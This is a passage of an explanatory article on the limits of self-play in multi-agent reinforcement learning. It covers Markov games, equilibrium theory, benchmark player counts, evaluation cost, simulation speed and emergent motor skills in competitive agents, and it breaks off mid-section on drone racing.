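# Limits of self-play as a route to multi-agent complexity in reinforcement learning

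## Self-play, populations and what counts as complexity

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play against, or alongside, copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Through self-play, TD-Gammon came to rival human experts at backgammon in the 1990s, AlphaZero surpassed the best humans at Go and chess, and OpenAI Five beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Nearly all the famous results come from games with two players or two small teams. Researchers disagree about what would extend the method further: longer training, more varied opponents and partners, many more agents in one world, or a world with more to learn.

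A central term in this dispute, "population", has two meanings. Average reward, the most natural measure of progress, can fall while every agent gets better.

### Games with several learners

A reinforcement learner observes its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward over time. A lone learner usually faces an environment whose rules don't change. With several learners, each is part of the others' environment, so a policy that once scored well may score badly after another learner improves. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this moving-target problem among the reasons multi-agent learning is fundamentally harder than single-agent learning.

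The standard formal model is the Markov game. One example is the simulated sumo match in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). Two agents, either four-legged "ants" or humanoids, stand in a round arena, and each tries to knock the other down or push it out.

- The *state* is everything true of the match at one instant, including the position and speed of every limb.
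- Each player's *observation* is the part of the state it has access to: its own joints, the opponent's relative position and joint angles, the distance to the edge, the time left.
- Its *action* is a set of forces at its joints, 17 of them for the humanoid.
- The *transition rule*, here a physics simulator, computes the next state from the current state and both players' actions together.
- Each player has its own *reward*: 1,000 points for winning and minus 1,000 for losing.

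Each player tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. Bansal and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a win 100 steps away counts about 61 percent as much as a win now.

Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly align. For example, two drivers at a junction each want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Games in practice do not always fit these categories neatly. The sumo match is not strictly zero-sum, because both wrestlers lose 1,000 points in a draw and so share an interest in avoiding one.

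A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given set of other policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these ideas with the prisoner's dilemma. If one prisoner confesses and the other lies, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. If both confess, they serve seven years each, and if both lie, they serve two. Confessing is the best response to a liar (one year instead of two) and to a confessor (seven instead of eight). Both confessing is therefore the only equilibrium, although each prisoner serves five years more than if both had lied. A learning process that converges in a mixed-motive game may therefore reach an outcome that is bad for every player.

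Equilibrium is a more attractive target in two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. If a player always chooses rock, an opponent who notices can win every round by playing paper. A policy's exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win against it.

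### The self-play loop

Self-play supplies the other players in such a game without anyone having to build them. In outline:

1. Start with a network whose weights are random, and store a copy.
2. Choose which stored copy, or copies, will fill the other seats.
3. Play a batch of episodes and record observations, actions and rewards.
4. Adjust the learner's weights so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely.
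5. Store a copy of the improved network and go back to step 2.

The variants differ mainly in step 2. Zhang and colleagues describe each by a table of the probabilities that the *i*-th version of the policy trains against the *j*-th. The simplest scheme always uses the latest copy, while fictitious self-play samples evenly from the whole history. An intermediate scheme samples evenly from the more recent part of the history, set by a parameter δ, where δ = 1 means only the latest copy, δ = 0.5 the newer half, and δ = 0 the whole history. Prioritised versions favour the old copies that the learner still struggles to beat. One such rule weights each copy by (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the learner's win rate against it. With *p* = 2, a copy that the learner beats half the time is sampled 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten.

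Training against the latest copy is appealing because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. If step 4 found an exact best response each time and the policy then stopped changing, that policy would be a best response to itself, which in a symmetric game is a Nash equilibrium. But the policy may never stop changing. In rock-paper-scissors, the loop would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, which is the simplest case of a non-transitive cycle. A learner can also forget how to handle strategies that its immediate predecessor did not use. To guard against this, OpenAI Five's designers had it play 80 percent of its games against its latest weights and 20 percent against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

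How much history to include seems to depend on the game. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo wrestlers with four different amounts of opponent history, set by δ, and matched them against one another. Humanoids trained on the newer half of the history won 63 percent of their matches on average, compared with 35 percent for those trained on the whole history and 25 percent for those trained only on the latest copy. Ants did best when trained on the whole history, winning 50 percent. The suggested reason is that an untrained ant flailing in a small arena is still an obstacle, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing.

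In the card game Big 2, by contrast, training against old copies of the policy worked less well than training against the current one. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports scores of 80.5, 50.2 and 32.5 percent on three comparisons for training against the current policy, and 75.4, 44.1 and 28.8 percent for training against a pool of earlier checkpoints. The training budget was small, however, and according to the paper, the pool's diversity might help in a longer run.

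Parameter sharing is a separate choice from self-play, though people often confuse the two. It means that several agents in the same episode run the same network. This makes training data easier to collect. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that the training batch grows in proportion to the number of agents that share. However, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) report in *Prism* that fully shared networks "often collapse into homogeneous behaviors".

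Agents that share one network often behave alike, but not always, because the network can still produce different actions from different observations. In the hide-and-seek experiments in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), hiders running a single network divided the work of building a shelter, each fetching its own box. Giving each agent a separate network led to the same stages of strategy but required more experience. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) lists several compromises between shared and separate networks, including giving each agent an identity number as input and sharing only some layers.

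### Two meanings of "population"

"Population" can refer to headcount, the number of agents acting in the same episode of the same world, or to the policy population, the set of separately trained policies from which an episode's players come. With parameter sharing, either can be large while the other is tiny.

A simulation can contain many agents but only one policy. Neural MMO is a simulated survival world modelled on massively multiplayer online games. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a first round in which 128 agents shared each map and a single submitted network controlled all of them. In the driving simulator in *Pictura* (2026), one policy controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and a single environment can hold more than a thousand of them.

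The Capture the Flag project of Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, is at the other extreme. Each match had only a handful of players, split into two small teams and drawn from a population of 30 policies. Each policy was a network that learned from its own games, and matchmaking favoured teammates and opponents of similar skill.

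Zhang and colleagues warn that the population size in their framework is "not the number of players", though they count stored past copies as members of the population. Past copies from one run descend from one another and tend to behave alike, so thirty checkpoints from one run provide less variety than thirty separate runs.

In a human online game, every player has a separate mind. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, treat this as the ideal but let groups of up to 16 agents share a network to save computation. Agents that share weights cannot gain a lasting advantage over one another, because whatever one learns, they all learn.

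### Emergent complexity, and why average reward misleads

In this literature, complexity is "emergent" when agents acquire elaborate behaviour that neither the rules nor the reward specified. Bansal and colleagues make the strong claim that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment itself, as in Go, which has simple rules but very deep strategy. In their own games, agents learned to block, duck and feint, though the reward specified none of these. The proposed mechanism is the autocurriculum, which *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) defines as a sequence of challenges that interacting learners generate for one another. In hide-and-seek, for example, when hiders learn to build a fort, seekers face the new problem of getting over a wall.

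There is no agreed measure of complexity, and average reward does not work as one. In a symmetric zero-sum game between copies of the same agent, average reward stays at zero throughout training. In other settings it changes, but sometimes in the opposite direction from complexity.

The plainest example is Neural MMO, where agents must find food and water to survive and, in some versions, can attack one another. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained agents with no goal except survival. Average lifetime rose as the agents learned to forage, then dropped as they learned to fight, while the quality of the equipment they gathered kept rising. On small maps, trained foragers lived an average of 132 time steps and trained fighters lived 52.

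The fighters' shorter survival need not mean that they learned less well, because the same study found a similar gap between two hand-written bots, which don't learn. The combat bot gathers food with the same code as the foraging bot and can also fight, so it is strictly more capable. Yet when each bot lived among its own copies, the combat bot lasted 77 steps and the foraging bot 252, because the combat bot's neighbours could fight too. In the 2019 experiments, Suarez and colleagues put trained groups into one world with combat switched on, and every group that had trained with combat beat every group that had only foraged.

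The competition also shows this effect. In the second round, nine policies shared each map, each controlling 14 of the 128 agents, and the remaining two agents were untrained. The winning policy completed 25.21 percent of its tasks against these mostly weaker opponents, up from 17.09 percent when it played only with copies of itself. Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the opposition, which is plausible, though the second round also used different maps.

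Average lifetime can be informative. Across the 86 entries in the first round, ranking by lifespan agreed closely with ranking by tasks completed (a correlation of 0.91), even though each policy played among copies of itself. Those entries all faced the same rules and probably differed a good deal in basic competence. Comparing averages across different rules, co-players or stages of training can mislead.

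### What researchers measure instead

Skill ratings such as Elo estimate strength from the results of matches between different policies. Suarez and colleagues fixed their scripted combat bot at 1,500 points and set a 100-point gap to represent a 95 percent win rate. The scripted forager, which had survived more than three times as long as the combat bot, scored 900. A rating is always relative to the policies being compared, and Baker and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a rising rating whether agents have found a new strategy or improved an old one.

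Counting distinct behaviours is a direct way to measure complexity. Baker and colleagues tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked in place. Such statistics are ambiguous, because total movement leaves out direction, and researchers have to think of them in advance. Jaderberg and colleagues instead used software to group short stretches of play into clusters. Some clusters matched recognisable tactics, such as waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. The analysis also showed that agents started following flag-carrying teammates and then stopped midway through training, so an agent with fewer behaviours is not necessarily a weaker player.

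Map coverage, the share of the world that agents visit, takes little compute to measure and is easy to picture. It suits worlds where new areas are hard to find. On randomly generated Neural MMO maps, Suarez and colleagues found that all their groups explored adequately, but tournaments separated strong groups from weak ones.

Robustness to unfamiliar players is the most demanding of these tests. Researchers can test it through cross-play, which puts policies from separate training runs into the same game, or by having the policies play with or against people. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, their wrestling agents did well against the opponent they had trained with but poorly against opponents from a run with a different random seed. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional games testers play against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours,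 talking freely and looking for weaknesses. The testers ended up winning 25 percent of games. A true best response could win at least that often, since a more patient adversary might have found more weaknesses.

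## Why most benchmarks have few players

Several standard benchmarks in multi-agent reinforcement learning are games with two or four players, but the one that researchers use most is not.

### How many players the benchmarks have

Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) released *OpenSpiel*, a library of games that they hoped would do for multi-agent learning what Atari games had done for single-agent learning. Its online catalogue, *Available games*, has 75 entries. Of these, 42 are for exactly two players, 21 allow three or more, and eight are for one player. Two others model infinitely many players, and two don't specify a number. Only bridge and euchre require exactly four players.

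Environments built for research vary more in player count. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 20 game-like environments. Twelve take at most eight players, four have a maximum between 15 and 30, and four support more than 100.

Most of the ranges in the table below come from that review. The range for Melting Pot, a suite of small social games, comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), and the one for Neural MMO comes from Suarez and colleagues. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) introduces a library with versions of several of the other games that run on graphics processors.

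| Benchmark | Players in one episode | Self-play in training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSpiel (chess, Go, poker and others) | mostly 2 | Usually |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 2–5 | Usually, with copies as partners |
| Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game | 2–4 | Often, with copies as partners |
| Pommerman, a bomb-laying contest | 2–4 | Sometimes |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | 2–27 learners | Only among teammates; the enemy is a script |
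| Google Research Football | 2–22 | Sometimes; the opponent is often a built-in bot |
| Melting Pot | 2–16, mostly about 8 | Mostly not in its designers' baselines |
| JaxMARL | 2–27 learners, depending on the game | Depends on the game |
| MAgent, a grid world for crowds | over 100 | Often, with a shared network |
| Neural MMO | 1–1,024 | Usually, with a shared network |

The best count of benchmark use covers only cooperative research. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022). SMAC appeared in 37 of the papers, the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple tasks for two to six agents, in 33, and matrix games, the third most common, in nine. For mixed-motive games, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that researchers tested most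 of the methods it covers on the same two games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In both, each player gains by neglecting or overusing a resource the whole group needs.

Researchers usually use SMAC with fewer learners than its maximum of 27. QMIX was the most popular algorithm in the sample that Gorsane and colleagues studied, and the five StarCraft scenarios on which researchers tested it most often have 5, 3, 8, 10 and 6 learning agents. A later version, SMACv2, is similar in scale, with tasks that range from five against five to 20 against 23, according to *ComaDICE* (2024).

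SMAC also lacks self-play between opponents. Each learning agent controls one soldier, and the opposing squad follows a fixed script (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The learning agents often share a network, so they learn alongside copies of themselves, but the opposing squad never improves. This removes half of the process that is supposed to generate new challenges. Rutherford and colleagues point out that the StarCraft II engine does not support competitive self-play without significant engineering work.

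*Melting Pot 2.0* departs from self-play in a different way. For most of its games, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained as many policies as the game had players, and no policy controlled two players in the same training episode.

Most board games, Overcooked and Pommerman fit the description "two or four players", and Hanabi nearly does. StarCraft, football and Melting Pot more typically have three to a dozen or so learners, and MAgent and Neural MMO have far more. The famous successes of self-play were in games with a small number of *sides*. Dota 2 has ten heroes, but they form two teams with opposed goals, and copies of one network played every hero on a team. That is close to a two-player zero-sum game, the kind for which self-play has the strongest theoretical guarantees.

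### What the theory promises for two players

Let V(μ, ν) be the first player's expected return when it uses policy μ and its opponent uses policy ν. In a zero-sum game the first player wants V to be high and the second wants it to be low. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, state the central fact, the minimax equation, for Markov games:

max over μ of [min over ν of V(μ, ν)] = min over ν of [max over μ of V(μ, ν)]

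The left side is the most that the first player can secure if the opponent knows its policy and responds perfectly. The right side is what the first player gets if the opponent must reveal a policy first. Because the two sides are equal, a player with an optimal policy loses nothing if the opponent knows it. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors.

It also follows that equilibrium policies are interchangeable. Suppose that (μ₁, ν₁) and (μ₂, ν₂) are both equilibria.

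1. Against μ₁, the second player cannot gain by switching from ν₁ to ν₂, so V(μ₁, ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁, ν₂).
2. Against ν₂, the first player cannot gain by switching from μ₂ to μ₁, so V(μ₁, ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂, ν₂).
3. The same argument with the labels swapped gives V(μ₂, ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂, ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁, ν₁).

All four values must therefore be equal, and the pairs (μ₁, ν₂) and (μ₂, ν₁) are also equilibria. So if two laboratories train agents separately by self-play and each finds an equilibrium, neither agent will do worse than the value of the game when they meet. Each agent has the same guarantee against any other opponent, though it may miss chances to exploit a weak one.

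Researchers have also proved that self-play can find such policies. Bai and colleagues' algorithm gets within ε of equilibrium in roughly H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions available to each player. The best earlier bound grew with S²AB, and when each player has 100 actions, AB is 10,000 while A + B is only 200.

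These guarantees apply to an algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible in a game as large as Go. Nobody has proved anything comparable for the large neural networks behind the famous results. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a popular learning rule that cycles in games with hidden information and converges only after a change to the players' payoffs. Bai and colleagues proved that finding a best response to a fixed opponent can be computationally hard even with two players, so although researchers in this setting know what they are looking for, they may be unable to measure exploitability exactly.

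### What a third player changes

In a simple three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of them one coin. If all three match, nobody pays. The game is zero-sum and has several equilibria. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails, because anyone who switches alone pays two coins. Everyone choosing at random is also an equilibrium.

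Now suppose that three laboratories train agents separately, and that two of the agents learn to always pick heads and the third learns to always pick tails. Each has learned an equilibrium policy, but when they play each other, the third loses two coins every round. An agent that learned to pick at random would still lose an average of one coin a round against two players who always pick heads. An equilibrium policy no longer guarantees anything against agents it did not train with, because it is safe only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium.

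In mixed-motive games, even two players can each learn an equilibrium strategy and still do badly together. At the junction described earlier, one equilibrium is for the first driver to go and the second to wait, and another is the reverse. If each driver has learned the equilibrium in which it goes first, they crash.

Equilibria also become harder to compute. Linear programming efficiently solves one-shot two-player zero-sum games. For general games, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding an equilibrium belongs to a class of problems for which most complexity theorists expect no efficient general method. Later work extended this result to two-player games that are not zero-sum. The table of payoffs also grows rapidly with the number of players. Gemp and colleagues give the example of a one-shot game with seven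 players and 21 actions each, which has 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, combinations of actions. With a payoff for each player, the full table has over 12 billion entries, compared with 882 for the two-player version. Gemp's team found an approximate equilibrium by sampling entries as needed.

A game with very many interchangeable players can be easier to analyze than one with only a few, because each player matters so little that a learner can treat the rest as a single distribution. This model is called a mean-field game, and under suitable conditions its solution approximates that of the *n*-player game more closely as *n* grows. Games between these extremes are difficult because they have too many players for the two-player theorems and too few for any player to be negligible. Gemp and colleagues write that beyond two-player zero-sum games "it is less clear what optimal play entails".

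### Pluribus

Self-play can succeed without a theoretical guarantee, as it did in poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019). Pluribus first built a general strategy through self-play. After a simulated hand, it estimated how much better each alternative action would have done and made the better ones more likely in future. This took eight days on one 64-core server, without graphics processors. During real games, Pluribus refined the strategy by searching ahead, assuming that each opponent might switch among four styles of play, such as folding or raising more often.

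Brown and Sandholm had their poker program, Pluribus, play 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. They judged the program by whether it beat strong human players. They did not claim that it had found an equilibrium, and they questioned whether an equilibrium was the right goal with six players.

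How far this carries over to other games is uncertain. Poker's rules forbid players to collude, and most players fold early, so many hands become two-player contests. A game that rewards alliances, such as Diplomacy, would be a harder test. Its seven players need one another's help to win, and Gemp and colleagues put the median number of options for a single player's move at about 10⁴⁶.

### The number of line-ups

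Without an equilibrium to aim for, researchers have to compare policies by having them play, and the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of players. In a symmetric game, what defines a line-up is how many seats each policy fills. With *n* policies and *k* seats, the number of distinct line-ups is

(n + k − 1)! / [k! (n − 1)!]

Ten policies can fill two interchangeable seats in 55 ways, counting 45 pairs of different policies and ten pairings of a policy with itself. If each seat has a different role, *n* policies can fill *k* seats in *n* to the power *k* ways.

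| Players | Line-ups of 10 policies, symmetric seats | Line-ups if every seat differs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 100 |
| 4 | 715 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 24,310 | 100 million |
| 16 | 2,042,975 | 10 quadrillion |

At 100 games per line-up, a complete comparison takes 5,500 games with two players and over 2.4 million with eight.

Researchers can evaluate policies without playing every possible line-up. Neural MMO's tournaments fit skill ratings to a sample of matches. Melting Pot places the policies under test among a fixed set of unfamiliar "background" players, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. Agapiou and colleagues offer more than 250 such scenarios for over 50 games, or about five per game. This makes testing practical, but a policy's score then depends on which few line-ups the designers chose.

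Even without this multiplication, rigorous benchmarking in reinforcement learning is often prohibitively expensive, according to Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) in *Position*. Gorsane and colleagues found that researchers used to repeat StarCraft experiments 10 to 20 times but dropped to about five after SMAC appeared, perhaps because it is slower to run. They also reanalysed the original SMAC data. QMIX beat a simpler method called VDN across all 14 maps, but the advantage disappeared on a plausible selection of six. The maps differ in the number of agents, among other things, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, includes this number among the details that can make a method look better than it is. A careful study would therefore repeat its tests with several different numbers of agents, which would add to the expense.

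### Learning with more learners

The moving-target problem also grows with the number of separate learners. In a game with eight learners, each has to adapt to seven changing policies, instead of the one it would face in a two-player game.

Teams also face the problem of credit assignment, or working out whose actions earned a shared reward. Suppose a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions, and each contribution varies at random by the same amount. An agent's own contribution accounts for half of the variation in the score in a team of two, but only a twentieth in a team of 20, so the agent in the larger team needs about ten times as many episodes to judge the effect of its own actions equally well. VDN and QMIX are designed to reduce this problem by learning a separate value estimate for each agent. VDN adds these estimates together to get the team's, while QMIX combines them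 more flexibly. The problem is much milder in games like Neural MMO, where agents can receive individual rewards.

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of how standard methods can fail with even a few agents. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five moves, two agents have 25 combinations and eight have 390,625. In grid worlds where a group had to spread out over a set of targets, the widely used MAPPO algorithm failed with eight agents, even after two billion interactions. The paper's own method, which trained a single agent to reach any given target and then matched agents to targets in a separate optimisation step, worked with 128 agents.

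The comparison favours their method, because they designed it for agents that do not get in one another's way. Still, it suggests that the number of agents alone did not make MAPPO fail. The hard part is learning how each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and this dependence can be much weaker in a large group than between two agents.

### Simulation cost, before and after graphics processors

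Larger groups also take longer to simulate. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a drone simulator that ran 35,500 steps a second with two drones per world, 17,800 with five, 8,100 with ten and 3,200 with 20. If each step moves every drone in the world, the simulator produced 71,000 drone movements a second with two drones per world and 64,000 with 20. A shared network that learns from every agent would therefore gather experience almost as fast with 20 drones as with two.

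Suarez and colleagues wrote Neural MMO, an environment for large numbers of agents, in ordinary Python, using techniques that let online games of the 1990s support player populations the size of small cities. With one consumer graphics card for the neural network and 32 processor cores for the simulated world, it could train agents on a billion observations in a few days. By 2021, an academic budget was therefore enough to train large numbers of agents together, provided that the world was simple and the agents shared a network.

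Since 2023, researchers have increasingly moved the simulated world onto the graphics processor, which runs thousands of copies at once and avoids moving data to and from the main processor. Using JaxMARL, Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 training runs of one small cooperative task in 198 seconds, while an older library needed 70 minutes for a single run. The speedup comes from running many copies. A single copy of that task ran slower in JaxMARL than in the original version, at 5,500 steps a second against 83,000, while 10,000 copies together reached 40 million.

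So far, this kind of hardware has sped up small environments more than large ones. Rutherford and colleagues timed SMAX, their replacement for SMAC, with agents acting at random. A battle of five against five went from 83 steps a second in SMAC to 2.7 million across 10,000 copies in SMAX, a gain of about 32,000 times. A battle of 27 against 30 went from 27 steps a second to 190,000, a gain of about 7,000 times. Part of each gain comes from SMAX's simpler combat rules. The small battle ran about three times as fast as the large one in SMAC, and runs about 14 times as fast in SMAX.

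One likely reason is that the simulator must check agents in pairs if they can see or bump into one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. In *IR-SIM* (2026), a robot simulator with simulated laser scanners reached about 2.05 million robot steps a second with ten robots per world, and 0.91 million with 100. Each world step moves every robot, so the number of world steps per second fell by a factor of more than 20. Another simulator ran out of memory with 100 robots at the largest batch size.

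When agents interact less, controlling more of them in each world can produce more agent steps a second. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), which replays recorded ship traffic, ran at 9.2 million steps a second on a data-centre graphics card when it controlled one ship per world, and at 124 million ship steps a second when it controlled every ship. An older simulator ran at 3,153 steps a second on ordinary processors with 32 processes. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the older program did more work at each step, but on a more closely matched task the new one was still about 405 times as fast.

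Games with elaborate rules gain less from running on a graphics processor, which works fastest when it applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. If one agent is trading, another is fighting and a third is building, the processor has to work through the different instructions in turn, so worlds with many different activities slow down most. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) gives this slowdown as a reason for continuing to build fast simulators for ordinary processors.

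Simulator speeds also exclude the computation needed for learning. When a hundred agents share one network, the processor can compute all their actions in one batch, but a hundred separate policies require storing, running and updating a hundred networks. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their Melting Pot agents for a billion steps and repeated every run three times. Fast simulation has let researchers run many agents in simple worlds with little compute, but it has helped less with training many separate policies.

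### Human games and the habit of comparison

Apart from mathematics and hardware, one reason for the preference for few players is that well-developed two-player games already exist. Gemp and colleagues attribute much of the multi-agent work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to "grand challenges in games", and people have spent centuries refining two-player games such as chess and Go. These games come with rules that reward deep strategy, records of expert play, and a champion whose defeat everyone understands. Building a new test environment takes more work, which Leibo and colleagues liken to designing a new computer game. And if the outcome of a many-player game depends on who else is playing, there may be no single champion to beat.

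Once a benchmark is popular, researchers keep using it so they can compare their results with earlier ones. SMAC came with free code for the leading algorithms, which made it an easy choice. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best methods were winning nearly every battle on most of its popular maps. *GRASP* (2026) still demonstrates a new method on SMAC's harder maps, along with SMACv2 and Google Research Football.

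Simulation now takes less compute, but most benchmarks still have few players. Rutherford and colleagues recommend minimum sets of tests for several kinds of research. They suggest versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies for mixed motives and other general-sum games, and Overcooked and two-player Hanabi for coordination with unfamiliar partners. They encourage broader testing, but their own comparison left out the two StarCraft-style maps with more than ten units because some of the algorithms needed too much memory.

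## The case that a few agents in self-play are enough

Two players, or two small teams, may be able to keep each other learning for as long as their game leaves room for better play. Bansal and colleagues argue that an agent's environment gets harder as its opponents improve, even if the rules never change. They also argue that playing against copies of itself keeps the difficulty matched to the agent's skill, so nobody has to design a series of harder tasks. On this view, a researcher who wants more complex behaviour should train for longer in a game with room for skill, and doesn't need to add agents.

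Self-play among a few agents has mostly produced four kinds of behaviour: motor skills, counter-strategies (including feints), the use of objects, and division of labour within a team. In simulated traffic, agents have also learned to share space with others that have their own destinations.

### Why an equal opponent helps

Reinforcement learning works by comparing outcomes, so an agent can't learn if every result is the same. For a game scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 when *p* is one half, but only about 0.01 when the learner wins 1% or 99% of its games. A beginner and a champion therefore learn little from playing each other. Playing against copies of itself keeps the learner's *p* close to one half throughout training.

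Baker and colleagues point out that an agent that has solved a fixed task has little room left to improve. They compare self-play to the arms races of natural selection, in which one species' adaptations create new problems for its neighbours. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a driving simulator, applies the argument to traffic, where the other cars a policy meets improve as the policy does.

This argument is incomplete, because an equal opponent keeps the contest close without ensuring that the players keep finding new strategies. They can cycle through the same few, as in rock, paper, scissors, or settle into a routine that neither gains by changing. Only experiments can show how much behaviour an arms race will produce in a particular game.

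The oldest evidence comes from board games, beginning with TD-Gammon's backgammon. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go starting from random play, given only the rules. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaZero did have the help of search, which many later systems lack. Before each move it searched ahead through possible continuations, and its network learned to imitate the moves that the search favoured. The network therefore always had a somewhat stronger player to learn from, which was itself plus the search.

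### Motor skill

Bansal and colleagues tested whether competition could also teach agents to control a body, which placing stones on a board doesn't require. They built three two-player games in addition to the sumo match described earlier.

- In *Run to Goal*, the players start face to face, and each tries to reach the opposite side first.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, one player tries to get across while the other blocks it. The blocker earns its full reward only if it is still standing at the end.
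- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out.

Ants learned to stand firm and to topple opponents with their legs. Humanoid blockers learned to raise their hands, and the runners eventually learned to duck. Sumo wrestlers adopted a stable stance and struck with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. A kicker close to the ball moved quickly left and right, apparently to mislead the goalkeeper. These descriptions come from watching the agents play, so the kicker's intent is an interpretation. Training runs that differed only in their random seed often produced different skills.

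Equal opponents were not enough to get this learning started. An untrained humanoid falls over almost at once, and in *Run to Goal* both players lose 1,000 points if neither arrives. Almost every early game therefore ends the same way, which leaves nothing to compare. To get past this, the researchers added an exploration reward for basics such as staying upright and moving forward:

reward at step *t* = α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × competition reward

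The competition reward is zero until the last step of the game. In most of the games, α fell to zero over the first 500 rounds of training (about 205 million steps, at 409,600 steps a round). In the penalty shoot-out, it fell to zero over the first 1,000 rounds. This was usually the first 10 to 15 percent of a run.

To check whether the exploration reward itself had produced the skills, Bansal's team trained other agents that kept it throughout. These lost clearly to agents that had gone on to compete without it. The wrestlers that kept the reward just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. The kickers that kept it carried the ball towards the goal, but a properly trained goalkeeper stopped them easily. Competition does seem to have produced the fighting skills, but only in agents that had first learned to stand and walk from human-designed rewards.

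Training also had to keep the opponents evenly matched. When two ants in *Run to Goal* always trained against each other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing each opponent at random from its past versions kept the contest closer. In the kicking task, agents succeeded when the ball's starting position varied gradually more during training. Those that always found the ball in the same place could score only from there, and those that faced widely varying positions from the outset never learned to kick.

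Long training made agents worse against unfamiliar opponents. Training a pool of three policies against one another partly solved this problem. The best humanoid wrestler from the pool clearly beat the best of three that had each trained by self-play alone, but the pool made little difference for ants.

Some of the skill was useful without an opponent. An agent trained to sumo wrestle and an agent trained only to walk each had to stay on their feet in a simulated wind for up to 500 steps. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker lasted 179. In the strongest wind, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. Results varied widely from one attempt to the next.

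More recent experiments have moved from simulated bodies to real machines. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones to race each other in simulation, then flew them in a real hall. The drones trained together but had separate networks rather than copies of the same one. A drone earned 10 points for passing through a gate ahead of its rival, 5 for passing through behind it, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It received small penalties for crashing and for turning sharply, and no direct reward for speed.

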